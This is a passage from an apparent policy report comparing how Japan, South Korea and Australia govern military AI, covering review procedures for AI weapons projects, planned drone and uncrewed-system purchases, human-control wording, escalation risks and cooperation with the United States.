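According to Yamaguchi (2026), the ministry began working on AI in the mid-2010s, but the effort gained momentum only with these two documents. Minoru Kihara, then defence minister, gave two reasons for the first in *Press Conference by Defense Minister Kihara on Tuesday, July 2, 2024* (2024): warfare was changing, partly because AI was starting to support commanders' decisions, and Japan's population was shrinking fast. The Self-Defense Forces, the country's armed forces, have fewer young people to recruit from every year.

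In its policy, Japan's Ministry of Defense (2024) picks seven areas for AI: finding and identifying targets, intelligence, command and control, logistics, uncrewed systems, cybersecurity and office work. The first three cover much of the kill chain. In command and control, the ministry wants AI to improve targeting and to offer commanders courses of action in time for a quick decision.

The policy is fairly cautious about how to adopt AI. Staff should first identify a problem and then ask whether AI can solve it, rather than adopt AI for its own sake. The ministry warns that AI has limits in unprecedented situations, which is a serious weakness in war because an enemy will try to create them. AI's role is to support human judgment, and the ministry has to ensure that people stay involved. The main risks it lists are errors, bias and misuse, and it does not list escalation.

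But the policy also ends with a warning against being slow. It says the ministry is at a turning point and could become either an efficient organisation that shapes its own future or an inefficient one stuck in its old ways. The policy came 18 months before Hegseth's acceleration memorandum, so Japan saw the need for speed without Washington's prompting. The ministry's concern was also milder than Hegseth's. It worried about becoming an outdated bureaucracy, but did not argue that speed justified accepting imperfect systems.

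### What Japan says it will not build

The 2024 policy repeats an earlier Japanese statement that the country has no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate without human involvement. In June 2025 the ministry applied this to its own projects in the *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025), under which a project must not produce an "autonomous weapon with lethal force that operates completely without human involvement". Japan also holds that no country should develop or use such weapons.

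The word "completely" causes the same difficulty as in the Paris declaration, because almost any weapon involves a person at some point. The guideline is a little stricter than that one sentence, because reviewers must also ask whether the design allows "an appropriate level of human judgment to intervene" and keeps the weapon within a responsible chain of command. The quoted phrase is very close to the American formula and just as vague about what level is appropriate.

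The ministry can also make the test stricter or looser. The guideline describes the test as Japan's current policy stance and allows for revision if international discussions produce new ideas that Japan finds convincing.

### A drone goes through the procedure

Suppose the ministry wants a small drone that searches a coastline for landing craft and proposes targets to an officer in charge of a missile battery. The guideline would apply because the drone is a new prototype that uses machine learning. It covers only the stages from concept to the end of development, so it apparently would not cover a finished drone that Japan bought abroad.

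The ministry first sorts the project by risk. If the AI's output does not affect any destructive function of the system it belongs to, the project is low-risk, and the office running it does most of the assessment itself. The office might argue for this category because the drone carries no weapon. The category depends on whether "the system" means the drone alone or the drone and the battery together, much as in the dispute over "operating together" in the Geneva text. A careful reviewer would include both, because the drone's proposals influence what the battery fires at.

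The project then needs a legal and policy review before it starts. The office presents its plans to a panel that includes legal experts, who ask whether the concept allows forces to tell military targets from civilian ones, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions from the choice of target to the attack. They also apply the test on human involvement, which the drone should pass because an officer decides whether to fire.

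If the designers added a warhead and wanted the drone to attack by itself when jamming cuts its link, people would still choose the stretch of coast and the type of target. The panel would have to decide whether that is an appropriate level of human judgment, a question Germany also faces with the HX-2. If the panel finds the project ineligible, the ministry cancels it before anyone has built anything.

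If the project passes, it counts as high-risk and goes to technical review. Ministry specialists examine it before it starts, before they approve the design, before testing and before operation, and consult outside experts if necessary. They ask when and how far the operator can intervene, what the operator is responsible for, what prevents excessive trust in the AI, and whether the developers used data that resembles real operating conditions.

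An appendix suggests tools for answering some of these questions, all from a toolkit the Pentagon published. One is a nine-question test of how much people trust a system. Another gives each of the software's predictions a confidence score and an outlier score. If the drone encountered a type of fishing boat that was missing from the software's training data, the outlier score could alert the officer that the prediction was unreliable.

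Under the guideline, a project stops if it fails the legal and policy review. The guideline is less clear about what happens to a prototype that fails a technical review, but presumably it goes back for changes.

The procedure also has a gap that matters after the strike on the school at Minab. Its questions cover the system's design and the data used to build and test it, but not whether the maps and target lists officers will use to check the system's proposals are up to date, or how much time officers should have for that check. The 2024 policy quoted a civilian guideline that data should be accurate and, where necessary, current, but the review questions do not include this.

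The Japan Times raises two other problems. Ministry officials screen the ministry's own projects, so their objectivity is open to doubt, and the reviews depend on how much companies disclose about AI that they regard as intellectual property. A further weakness is that the ministry promised only to consider projects that had already begun by June 2025 individually. Its summary, *The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025), shows that these include important projects, such as a programme on AI for drones that has run since 2022 and one for an uncrewed combat-support vessel that began in 2024.

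Even so, few governments have published a procedure under which lawyers can end a weapons project at the concept stage. Gen Nakatani, then defence minister, said in *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani on Friday, June 6, 2025* (2025) that the ministry's rules were meant to manage risk and to be predictable for companies, so that more of them would take part and Japan would use more AI in its equipment.

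### Fifty thousand uncrewed systems

The government plans to revise its three main security documents (the National Security Strategy, the National Defense Strategy and the Defense Buildup Program) and was aiming for 18 December 2026, according to CCTV News' *日本拟年内修订“安保三文件”* (2026). Sina Military's *日本拟修改安保三文件强调AI运用* (2026) cites a report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo that full use of AI will be central to strengthening Japan's defences.

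The most detailed figures come from CCTV News' *“温水煮青蛙” 日本渐进式布局军用AI暗藏多重风险* (2026). CCTV is Chinese state television and is hostile to Japan's rearmament, but it attributes the numbers to people in Japan who know the draft. They say Japan is considering buying about 52,000 uncrewed systems in the five fiscal years from 2027 to 2031, including:

| Type | Reported number |
|---|---|
| Long-range drones for attacking ground targets | About 10,000 |
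| Drones for intelligence and surveillance | About 7,500 |
| Anti-ship drones | About 1,300 |
| Ground vehicles for combat support and guarding bases | About 1,200 |
| Underwater vehicles, some for laying mines or launching long-range missiles | About 200 |
| Surface vessels for rescue and launching missiles | More than 30 |

These types add up to only about 20,000, so the report leaves more than half of the total unexplained. AI and uncrewed systems together would cost about 7 trillion yen, six times as much as under the current plan. Officials had not decided where the money would come from.

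If the numbers are roughly right, they will strain the 2025 procedure, which suits a few large development projects. A force of 10,000 attack drones would probably include finished products, which would raise the HX-2 question on a much larger scale.

Japan is also preparing to use AI in command. On 1 December the Communist politician Taku Yamazoe asked the government in an upper-house committee to stop introducing command-and-control AI and instead lead the writing of international rules, according to *自衛隊指揮ＡＩ導入やめよ* (2026) in his party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata. CCTV asserts that Japan intends to import the American system that mistakenly bombed a school in Iran, but does not name the system. How far AI contributed to that strike is still in dispute.

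### The vision of November 2026

The defence ministry replaced its 2024 AI policy after little more than two years. Its minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, said AI changes rapidly and the ministry would not hesitate to revise its policy, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry to Release AI Guidelines at End-Nov* (2026). He wanted the new text to balance the rapid spread of AI with greater safety.

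The resulting Defence AI Vision of 27 November is more ambitious than the 2024 policy, which Kojima (2026), in *防衛省はなぜAI活用を急ぐのか*, finds somewhat restrained by comparison. The ministry now wants to move from individual uses of AI to changing how Japan exercises its defence power. It still says that Japan does not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate without human involvement.

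The wording on human control also changed. The old policy required the ministry to ensure human involvement, while the new one says that "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility". A Kyodo report in The Straits Times, *Japan Defence Ministry’s new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026), describes the new wording as stronger. It is stronger on accountability but may be weaker on involvement, because a commander can be responsible for an attack without taking part in the decision. However, Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *防衛省がAI活用の新指針、5原則の1番目は「判断と責任は人間」* (2026) reports that the first of the vision's five principles reserves both judgment and responsibility for people. The vision also warns staff against blindly accepting AI recommendations. On balance, Japan seems to have kept its position on human control while adding much more about speed.

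Escalation is less prominent. The concerns Kyodo mentions are disinformation and cyberattacks. The 2026 defence white paper notes that AI has accelerated military decisions, but News On Japan's *Japan Defense White Paper Highlights AI and Drone Warfare* presents this as a feature of modern war, to which countries are responding with more drones and AI. The clearest warnings come from the government's critics. The Communist politician Mikishi Daimon fears that a military AI system would not be bound by Japan's principle of using force only in self-defence and might lead to a pre-emptive attack. A Chinese researcher quoted by CCTV worries that an AI error in a sensitive area near Japan could set off a clash. His government has an interest in saying so, but the danger is real where Chinese and Japanese ships and aircraft meet regularly. Japan has accepted warnings about escalation in UN and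 summit texts, so, like Britain, it seems to leave the subject mainly to its diplomats.

### Working with the Americans

Japan has borrowed from the United States for its rules and institutions. The 2024 policy proposed learning from other countries through the Pentagon-led AI Partnership for Defense. The ministry's procurement agency modelled a new research institute on two Pentagon bodies, DARPA and the Defense Innovation Unit, according to RSIS (2025). In December 2023 the two countries also agreed to jointly research AI for drones that could fly alongside Japan's next fighter jet.

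The new vision aims to help Japanese and American AI work together better in understanding the battlefield, supporting decisions and using data, while Japan keeps making its own decisions. It also calls for Japan to avoid relying too heavily on any one supplier and to keep enough expertise at home to evaluate, improve and stop AI systems. The ministry accepts that this doesn't mean making everything in Japan. Kojima thinks even this more limited aim is difficult because American companies dominate AI to such an extent.

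The Defense Science and Technology Board's *指揮統制支援と無人アセットへのAI活用推進* (April 2026) observes that the United States has clearly moved to missions in which the use of AI is assumed, and links this shift to faster adoption in Japan. The board advises the ministry, and its report is not official policy. The board treats the American shift as a development to keep up with, much as the 2024 policy treated earlier American and Chinese work on military AI.

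### Can middle powers set conditions?

Ariga, a research fellow at the Japan Institute of International Affairs, thinks countries like Japan could do more than keep up. She distinguishes between "capability acceleration", where success means getting AI to the troops quickly, and "responsible use", where it means legal compliance and safeguards. She considers the two compatible but says their supporters work in different forums, use different vocabularies and increasingly fail to engage with each other's arguments.

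Like the critics of NATO's reliance on American software, Ariga worries that US allies could end up using systems that have not gone through the safeguards they publicly support. She compares the allies to foreign owners of the F-35 fighter, who rely on software, data and supplies that the United States controls.

Ariga's solution starts from the fact that the United States also depends on other countries for the minerals, chip factories, equipment and data it needs to build military AI. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains for AI and chips, reflects this need. Ariga wants the initiative's middle powers to agree on common requirements for testing, auditing, documentation and incident reporting, and to make them a condition for taking part in joint projects or using shared computing power. Safeguards would then come in before companies and armies had settled the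 main design choices, when adding them is easiest.

Japan's conduct supports the first half of this argument. The ministry addresses speed and safeguards in the same documents, and Nakatani presented the review procedure as a way to get more AI into equipment. The dependence is also visible, since Japan's strictest rules cover what it develops but apparently not what it buys.

The second half is more doubtful. The technical requirements in Japan's guideline cover most of what Ariga wants in a common standard, and the Pentagon could hardly call them foreign, since the suggested tools come from its own toolkit. But Japan has applied the requirements to its own projects, and there is little public sign that it has tried to make them a condition for anyone else. Its diplomacy has been similarly careful. It signed the A Coruña text and voted for the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons and military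 AI, but it abstained on AI in nuclear command and reportedly resisted binding rules in Geneva.

Japan has good reason for this caution. It relies on American protection against China, whose military activities Japan's white paper calls the greatest strategic challenge the country has faced. Japan has influence as a supplier only if it might withhold chip materials or technology, but doing so would hurt the forces that Japan expects to defend it, and Washington could retaliate in many ways.

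Ariga also sees the Pentagon's dependence on private companies as an opening for middle powers, because American forces kept using Claude in Iran after the ban on Anthropic. She recommends that middle powers support companies that build safeguards into their models. This opening has probably narrowed since she wrote, because under Trump's June memorandum a company that sided with Japan on safeguards could lose a much larger customer in Washington.

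Japan may have more influence as a buyer. If it does spend 7 trillion yen on AI and uncrewed systems, foreign companies will want a share, and the defense ministry could require their products to pass the same reviews as Japanese prototypes. Japan would not need an international agreement or have to threaten anyone's chip supply, but it would have to accept that some of the 52,000 systems would arrive later.

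## South Korea

Like Japan, South Korea is short of recruits, and it has a hostile army across its land border. Its armed forces had about 450,000 troops in July 2025, a fifth fewer than six years earlier, while North Korea has around 1.2 million. South Korea has done more than almost any other ally to write international principles for military AI. It hosted the summit that produced the Seoul Blueprint, and it and the Netherlands sponsor the UN resolution on military AI. At home, its defence ministry has mostly talked about adopting AI faster.

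### The reasons for speed

In September 2025 a ministry official told the news service MLex that the ministry was moving from studying AI to adopting it as broadly as possible. Yoo (2025) linked the change to President Lee Jae Myung's pledge to make AI the main driver of economic recovery. The ministry planned to start with administration, manpower management and surveillance, and to move to large-scale combat uses later.

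Two months later the defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, gave a military reason. He said that with troop numbers falling, AI was "no longer optional but an essential element of military strength", according to the Ministry of National Defense's *Preparing for the future battlefield through innovation and cooperation* (2025). He called the present a "golden window" for developing AI.

The government's most specific argument is that weapons procurement is too slow for AI. According to the National AI Strategy Committee's national AI action plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), AI develops in cycles of three to six months, while a traditional weapon takes more than ten years to acquire. A weapon ordered on that schedule could arrive with software about 20 generations out of date. The committee therefore wants a different purchasing system for defence AI.

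Others also want faster decisions in battle. Kwak Ki-ho, who heads the state's defence AI research institute, told a business audience in July 2026 that adopting AI had become a matter of survival. Jeong (2026), in *미래전 승패는 무기 아닌 데이터*, reports that Kwak referred to the wars in Iran and Ukraine and argued that victory depends on how quickly an army can connect its data, reach a judgment and use scattered weapons as a single force. His argument is closer to the Pentagon's thinking than the one about procurement.

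The Ministry of National Defense changed course four months before Hegseth's acceleration memorandum, so Washington did not start the shift. The ministry's older plan, *Defense Innovation 4.0*, already called for units built around teams of crewed and uncrewed systems. The action plan mentions Trump's AI plan of July 2025, but as background on what the leading powers are doing, alongside a Chinese plan.

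American companies have been more direct. In July 2026, the head of drone maker Shield AI's Korean office told the audience at a conference in the National Assembly to stop delaying and act now, according to ZDNet Korea's *국방 AI 골든타임, 핵심은 ‘속도전’* (2026).

### What the ministry is buying

*South Korean Military-AI Integration* (Choi, 2026) is the best overview in English. Choi works at the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, a government-funded think tank. The table also includes newer projects from Korean press reports: a language model for commanders (Kang, 2026, *242억원 '국방 특화 LLM' 사업*), a platform for training AI on classified data (Kang, 2026, *군사비밀 데이터도 AI 학습에 활용*) and a package of civilian technologies (Kim, 2026, *Launching Drones via Tactical Phones and Conducting Joint Operations with AI Interpretation*).

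| Programme | Reported cost (won) | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| AI that analyses camera footage from the border and coast | No figure | In use |
| AI upgrade of the command system shared with US forces | 93.7 billion | Operational by 2029 |
| Language model for command and control | 24.2 billion | September 2026 to February 2030 |
| Platform for training AI on classified data | About 21.4 billion | 15 months from contract |
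| 20 projects using civilian AI, including drones launched from soldiers' phones | 40 billion | Launched August 2026 |
| "AI staff officer" to assist commanders | No figure | 2028 |
| Hanwha's loitering weapon, which uses AI to find targets in flight | No figure | 2029 |

In 2026, South Korea's government quadrupled its budget for AI in command, intelligence analysis, target identification and autonomous driving to 142.7 billion won (roughly $100 million). That is still only about 0.2 per cent of defence spending, although other programmes also include AI.

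Much more money goes to the weapons that AI would help direct. Lee (2026) reports in *국방부, '핵추진잠수함 특별법'·대미 협의 본격화* that the draft budget for 2027 contains 22.7 trillion won for new equipment, including drones and defences against them.

Choi also lists 500,000 war drones among the ministry's goals. The number probably refers to people, because in September 2025 the ministry announced a plan to train 500,000 "drone warriors", which would make flying a drone a basic skill for conscripts. The difference matters for human control because the army could not easily operate half a million drones one by one. If the drones outnumbered the trained soldiers, they would have to do much of the work without human operators.

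Most of these systems are for surveillance or advice. The border cameras replace or assist sentries, and the "AI combat staff" that the ministry wants in the longer term would help commanders on the battlefield. The Hanwha weapon is the main exception. Choi's description leaves open whether it may attack a target that no operator has marked, a question Germany also faces with the HX-2.

The main suppliers are South Korean. Hanwha Systems and Naver Cloud won preferred-bidder status for the language model, and Samsung SDS is leading development of the phones. The ministry also wants "sovereign AI", meaning models and infrastructure under national control, which it links to trust in the technology (Oh, 2026, *국방부, '소버린 AI'·국방AI법으로 신뢰 기반 구축 나선다*). It should therefore be able to inspect and change its software more easily than NATO can with Maven. It could also use the contract to require a minimum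 time for checking each target and a record of every target the software proposed.

### A national law that exempts defence, and a bill to fill the gap

South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, passed on 26 December 2024 and took effect in January 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Not the End but the Beginning"*. Like the EU's law, it exempts AI developed and used only for defence or national security. A presidential decree specifies which systems qualify.

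On 27 January 2026, 33 politicians from the ruling party and the largest opposition party proposed a separate defence law, the Act on National Defense Artificial Intelligence (MLex, 2026, *Law to govern AI in defense sector proposed in South Korea*). Such cross-party support is unusual in South Korean politics. The law would go further than the rules in Britain and Japan, which regulate their military AI projects through ministry documents.

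The bill's sponsors want both a national strategy for developing military AI and a legal framework to regulate it. Choi traces the idea to the AI action plan, which aimed to turn military AI from an experiment into a permanent part of operations. The ministry told parliament in October that the law would ensure safety and reliability in developing and using AI. Those requirements are useful, but a weapon can be safe for its operators and always hit its target without anyone having decided to fire it. The law's effect on human control will depend on whether it also assigns that decision to a person.

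An ethics guideline may already cover this, but Ahn's ministry did not mention one when it described its AI plans in November 2025. South Korea has no equally prominent counterpart to Britain's JSP 936 or Japan's guideline, which both set out what project teams must show before a system goes ahead.

The law is also late. The Assembly was originally due to pass it by the middle of 2026, but in September the National AI Strategy Committee was still calling for early passage (Park, 2026, *국가AI전략위, AI 보안 전면화·국방 특화 AI 등 성과 낸다*), and a month later the ministry was aiming for the end of the year. Meanwhile, the ministry had reorganised itself around AI, with a new assistant minister and a planning bureau, and had launched the 20 civilian-technology projects.

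### How an error could spread

A false alarm is more dangerous in Korea than in most places. Seoul is within range of North Korean artillery, and a 2022 North Korean law provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces.

North Korea has been laying mines and putting up fences along the border. In fog, a camera might classify soldiers carrying fence posts as an armed assault. A sentry who receives the alert can look again. But if the alert also goes to a command system that has already matched the nearest North Korean guns with weapons that could destroy them, an officer may have a complete strike plan before anyone has confirmed the alert.

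Choi describes three ways in which AI could make a crisis worse:

- Imperfect software adds uncertainty, and one side may respond to something that did not happen.
- Faster decisions can mean an earlier start to fighting, with less time to communicate with the other side.
- Networked forces depend on a few hubs. If North Korea jammed or struck one of them for a limited purpose, Seoul or Washington might take it for the start of a general attack.

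Her most serious warning concerns South Korea's plans against the North's nuclear weapons. One of them, called Kill Chain, is to destroy North Korean missiles before launch. The military wants AI to identify and track the targets and to speed up the decision to strike. If North Korea's leaders believed this would work, they might use their nuclear weapons before they lost them, even if the software were less capable than they believed. South Korean claims about its accuracy could therefore both deter an attack and increase the North's fear of losing its weapons.

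AI could also calm a crisis. Choi thinks accurate border monitoring might reduce false alerts and let each side check that the other is keeping an agreement. A better camera, for example, would have recognised the fence posts. The effect depends largely on whether the military uses the time it saves to check the alert or to fire sooner.

South Korean defence officials discuss accidental clashes, but apparently not as a danger of AI. In its October report to parliament, the defence ministry promised to respond firmly if North Korean soldiers crossed the border and to take measures to prevent accidental clashes. It also promised to update its list of targets in the border area, a sensible precaution after the strike on the school at Minab, although the ministry did not link the two. It covered AI separately in the same report, as a matter of laws, data and organisation.

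The Iran war does not seem to have changed this. Ahn briefed parliament on 17 March 2026, less than three weeks after the war began. According to the Ministry of National Defense's *Fully Committed to Building an Advanced, Strong Military Trusted by the People* (2026), he spoke about the fighting spreading across the Middle East and listed an "AI-based robust military" among the year's priorities. The ministry's account does not mention AI targeting. South Korea's official warnings about AI and escalation are in the texts its diplomats have negotiated, including the Seoul Blueprint.

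### Cooperation with the United States

At the annual meeting of the two countries' defence ministers in November 2025, Ahn and Hegseth promised to work together on new military technology, including AI and teams of crewed and uncrewed systems, according to the U.S. Department of War's *57th Security Consultative Meeting Joint Communique* (2025). They also wanted a committee on defence technology, chaired by their deputies, to hold its first meeting as soon as possible, which suggests that joint work was at an early stage. The communique does not mention human control or the risk that AI could escalate a crisis.

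Officials of both countries said in May 2026 that they wanted to carry out what the ministers had agreed, according to the Department of Defense. In October, Hegseth and Ahn's successor, Kang Shin-chul, postponed the 2026 annual meeting to early 2027 and arranged to meet in Washington in December (Bahk, 2026, *Korea-US annual security meeting pushed to early 2027*). South Korea has also been looking for other partners, and agreed with Japan in June to cooperate on defence AI (Park, 2026, *Korea, Japan defense chiefs agree to cooperate on AI*).

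The main issue in the alliance is wartime command. If war broke out today, an American general would command the combined South Korean and American forces. Seoul aims to take over this role in 2028 and needs to show that it can manage a war. This is one reason for the AI upgrade of the shared command system, which is meant to analyse the situation and support commanders' decisions. The upgrade isn't due until 2029, so a South Korean commander might have to start without it. The defence ministry will be under pressure to speed up the software's development and testing.

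In South Korea, each ally would depend on the other's software. American officers would work with a system that a South Korean company had upgraded, whereas NATO headquarters use an American program. The Americans will also have their own systems, but each side will need to know how the other's software picks and ranks targets. Choi recommends that the two countries agree on safeguards and shared protocols for AI in their combined command. They may have begun to do so in private, but the 2025 communique contains no such commitment.

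### Has hosting the norms constrained South Korea?

South Korea signed the A Coruña text without the United States and voted for the UN resolutions that Washington opposed. Politicians from both main parties want a law on defence AI, which the defence ministry justifies on safety grounds. South Korean institutions have also responded to criticism from abroad. In 2018 more than 50 foreign researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a leading university, over a weapons laboratory it had opened with Hanwha. KAIST's president promised not to develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, and the researchers called off the boycott within days.

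The case that the principles agreed in Seoul have not restrained South Korea is stronger. The ministry is not publicly known to have cancelled, delayed or redesigned any programme because of them. The law that might make them binding has been delayed by at least several months, while purchases went ahead. When diplomats discussed binding rules in Geneva, South Korea reportedly resisted them, though it did not obstruct the talks.

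In the action plan, the government tells the foreign ministry to use the REAIM summits, the G20 and other forums to promote South Korean initiatives and lead the debate on AI governance. Hosting a summit serves those aims whether or not it changes anything at home.

South Korea also helped write these principles, so they unsurprisingly permit what it was planning to do. A government can cite "appropriate" human involvement for a border camera, a language model and quite possibly a loitering weapon. The defence AI law is a fairer test of South Korea's commitment to human control. The National Assembly could add the Seoul Blueprint's wording on human judgment and control to the law, and require that officers have enough time and information to exercise both. This would bind the Kill Chain planners, who want to reduce the time it takes to decide on a strike.

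## Australia

Australian officers are also debating how much time and information they need before approving a strike. They expect to fight alongside American forces and to use some of the same software. A July 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army site, argued that Australia had not told its commanders which standard of human control to apply in these joint operations. The article is one author's opinion rather than policy, but it describes the problem more concretely than the government's documents do.

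### Ninety seconds to decide

In the article's example, an Australian commander is on duty in a coalition headquarters at 2:47 a.m. when a partner country's AI model recommends a target with a confidence score of 0.94. Analysts the commander has never met have spent 16 hours recording activity around the target. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. Unsure whether the partner's standard or Australia's applies, the commander improvises a procedure and approves the strike, which goes as planned, partly through luck.

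The article compares the formulas of the United States, Britain, NATO and the 42 states that declared themselves ready to negotiate in September 2025. It attributes "meaningful human control" to the 42 states, although their statement was mainly about starting negotiations. Humanitarian law applies whichever formula a country uses, but the formulas differ in the procedures, training and records they imply. In the commander's case, they would probably work out like this:

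| Formula | Does it cover software that only recommends targets? | What it would mean for the commander |
|---|---|---|
| United States: "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Not directly | Approving the strike could be enough, even without knowing how the model chose the target |
| Britain: "meaningful human control" through context-appropriate involvement | Yes | Before deployment, a project team would have to work out what an officer can really check in 90 seconds |
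| NATO: "appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility | Yes | It would have to be clear who answers for the strike, but the check itself could be brief |
| 42 states: "meaningful human control" | Not directly | If it did apply, the commander would need enough time and information to refuse, so the army might have to let some targets go |

The article overlooks the difference in coverage. An Australian who asked for the American standard in this case might get the US targeting manual instead of Directive 3000.09.

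According to the article, Australian commanders in practice follow whichever standard the partner has built into the tool. The article argues against Australia adopting "meaningful human control" as its own doctrine, but suggests procedures with a similar aim that units could try immediately. An operator would read out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's name and the source of its data, and the commander would acknowledge each one. A second officer would have to approve riskier strikes. The legal officer would ask five set questions, starting with whether the target looks lawful on evidence independent of the AI.

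Asking that question could catch a mistake like the one at Minab, but the legal officer would have only 30 seconds for all five questions, or six seconds each. The article allows some delay when a second officer is involved but otherwise treats the 90 seconds as fixed. An army could instead decide in advance to always allow more time for some targets, such as buildings.

### The policy of March 2026

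The rules that the article finds incomplete are in the Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026). Australia's first government-wide AI policy had exempted Defence, as Brookes reported in *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability*. The new settings cover all AI for use by the armed forces and the department, from research to retirement, including decision-support software.

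The settings describe human judgement and accountability as central to lawful use but do not contain the phrase "meaningful human control". Personnel must exercise "informed judgement and care", which is very close to the wording NATO borrowed from the Pentagon. Australia's wording is closer to the American and NATO formulas than to the British one. The Cove is right that it gives a commander no operational standard.

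Each AI system must have an Accountable Officer, who documents its risks and limits and formally hands them over when the system passes to someone else. The officer must also ensure the system has a suitable "control model", meaning an arrangement between people and machines. Examples include a person in or on the loop, but also "Machine-Machine-Teaming", in which systems work with each other. The policy, like Britain's, does not prohibit any particular kind of system.

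The department's examples of Accountable Officers are people who manage or design a capability, not commanders who use it in battle. Commanders answer for their own decisions. In the 90-second case, the software belongs to another country, and the settings do not specify who, if anyone, would be its Accountable Officer.

Australia must also review the legality of new weapons. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires it to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal in some or all circumstances. For a drone that recognises vehicles by itself, lawyers would ask whether it can reliably tell a tank from a tractor. They might approve it for open desert but not for a town. The United States never ratified the protocol. The Pentagon reviews its weapons under its own rules, but its approval does not fulfil Australia's legal duty.

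This review system suits missiles better than software. A program that only recommends targets may not count as a weapon, although lawyers could treat it as a means or method of warfare. The program may also change after its review. The settings allow for reviews throughout a system's life, and The Cove argues that the department should specify when an updated, retrained or replaced model needs a new review.

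The article's example is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's models. A court in California then granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but an appeals court in Washington denied its request for an emergency stay in April. An ally whose targeting tool ran on Claude could not have known which model its officers would be using by the summer.

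### Escalation

The settings contain no warning that AI could start or widen a conflict, even though one of their stated purposes is to implement the REAIM texts of 2023 and 2024, which both mention escalation. They do not list the A Coruña text, which Australia also signed. This is probably because the department had largely written the settings before that summit, since they carry a 2025 copyright date and still refer to the 2024 defence strategy.

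In April, the government published the Australian Department of Defence's *2026 National Defence Strategy* (2026). Its two-page summary describes an era in which "thresholds against the use of force are being eroded". The summary also lists advances in AI and autonomous systems among the features of that era, but does not link them to the eroding thresholds. According to *Artificial intelligence in the defence context* by Harvey, a retired air marshal, the full strategy acknowledges that AI is changing the role of human decision-making. In another commentary, also titled *2026 National Defence Strategy*, Harvey finds that explicit planning to manage escalation is largely missing.

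In *Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Defence Forces*, Turillazzi, a doctoral researcher at the Australian National University, proposes a "slow mode" for decision-support software in crises. She does not want Australia to adopt AI more slowly. In slow mode, the software would need more evidence for its conclusions and would have to show officers which of them were uncertain. In a standoff with Chinese ships, for instance, it would be slower to label an approaching vessel hostile.

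Turillazzi also recommends that Australia publish a list of what it will not automate, so that other countries are less likely to assume the worst. The list would offer limited reassurance, because China could not check whether Australian software was in slow mode, but Australian officers and politicians could hold the department to it. Australia has already been bolder on this subject abroad than at home. It was the only one of the seven allies to vote for the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command.

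### Ghost Bat and Ghost Shark

*Australia's 2026 National Defence Strategy* (Laird, 2026) reports that Australia plans to spend A$12–15 billion on autonomous and uncrewed systems over ten years. This is about 3 per cent of its planned A$425 billion investment in military capability. Australia has set aside more than twice as much for targeting and long-range strike, including networks that connect sensors to weapons.

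Australia's best-known uncrewed aircraft is the MQ-28A Ghost Bat, a jet that Boeing Australia developed to fly alongside crewed aircraft. In December 2025 the government announced another A$1.4 billion for a first operational fleet. Air Vice-Marshal Nicholas Hogan told a parliamentary inquiry that the aircraft is "semi-autonomous". He said it can move autonomously but that "we always have a person in control of it", either on the ground or in another aircraft. His evidence appears in the Parliament of Australia's *Uncrewed/Autonomous Systems and their integration into the Joint Force*.

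The Ghost Bat is also becoming a weapon. In a December 2025 test, it shot down a target drone with an air-to-air missile after an operator aboard a crewed surveillance aircraft authorised the shot. A larger version has internal bays for such missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U-2 Would Avoid Chopping Block Under Draft Spending Bill* (2026). A person clearly approved this particular attack, but the test was a planned trial with a working data link, which an enemy would try to jam.

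Human control is harder to maintain over the Ghost Shark, a large uncrewed submarine that the navy developed with the Australian arm of the American company Anduril. The first fleet will cost A$1.7 billion. The Defence Ministers' *Equipping the Royal Australian Navy with next generation autonomous undersea vehicles* (2025) lists its roles as intelligence, surveillance and strike. Radio waves hardly penetrate seawater, so a submerged Ghost Shark far from home cannot easily send an operator a picture of a target and wait for an answer. It can come up to communicate, but this makes an enemy more likely to find it. People therefore have to exercise much of their control before it leaves port.

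In October 2026 the government revealed that the Ghost Shark and two other uncrewed vessels could carry cargo such as supplies, aerial drones and sea mines. An attack with mines might go like this:

1. A commander approves a minefield outside an enemy port and decides which kinds of ship should set the mines off.
2. The Ghost Shark makes its own way to the area and releases the mines.
3. Days or weeks later, a mine detects a ship that fits its settings and explodes.

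Navies have used mines for well over a century, and international law has rules for them, but nobody approves each explosion. A modern mine that distinguishes between ships by their sound or magnetic field does much the same thing as an autonomous weapon. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 exempts mines, so an Australian officer who relied on it would find no guidance on them. The Defence Ministers' *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (2026) does not explain who may order a Ghost Shark, an uncrewed submarine, to release a weapon, or whether the submarine could ever release one without contacting anyone.

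### Shared systems under AUKUS

Australia, Britain and the United States formed the AUKUS security partnership in 2021. Its first pillar is to provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and its second covers other advanced technology, including AI and autonomy. In a trial in Britain in April 2023, the three countries exchanged AI models and retrained them while drones were in flight. That December they announced that they would use common algorithms on their patrol aircraft to process data from each other's sonobuoys, floating sensors that use sound to detect submarines.

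The second pillar of AUKUS is moving from trials to equipment. In May 2026 the three defence ministers chose its first "signature project", which will develop payloads and supporting systems for uncrewed undersea vehicles. Australia brought some of its payloads to a joint exercise in San Diego in October.

Australia could adopt American assumptions through such systems without anyone intending it. The US Navy has far more submarines than Australia and probably far more recordings for training sonar software. Software trained mostly on those recordings might do worse in the shallow tropical waters north of Australia, where snapping shrimp make a constant crackling noise. As with NATO's targeting software, the designers would also have set the confidence threshold and chosen what the screen shows. An Australian officer who saw only "probable submarine" would be relying on those choices.

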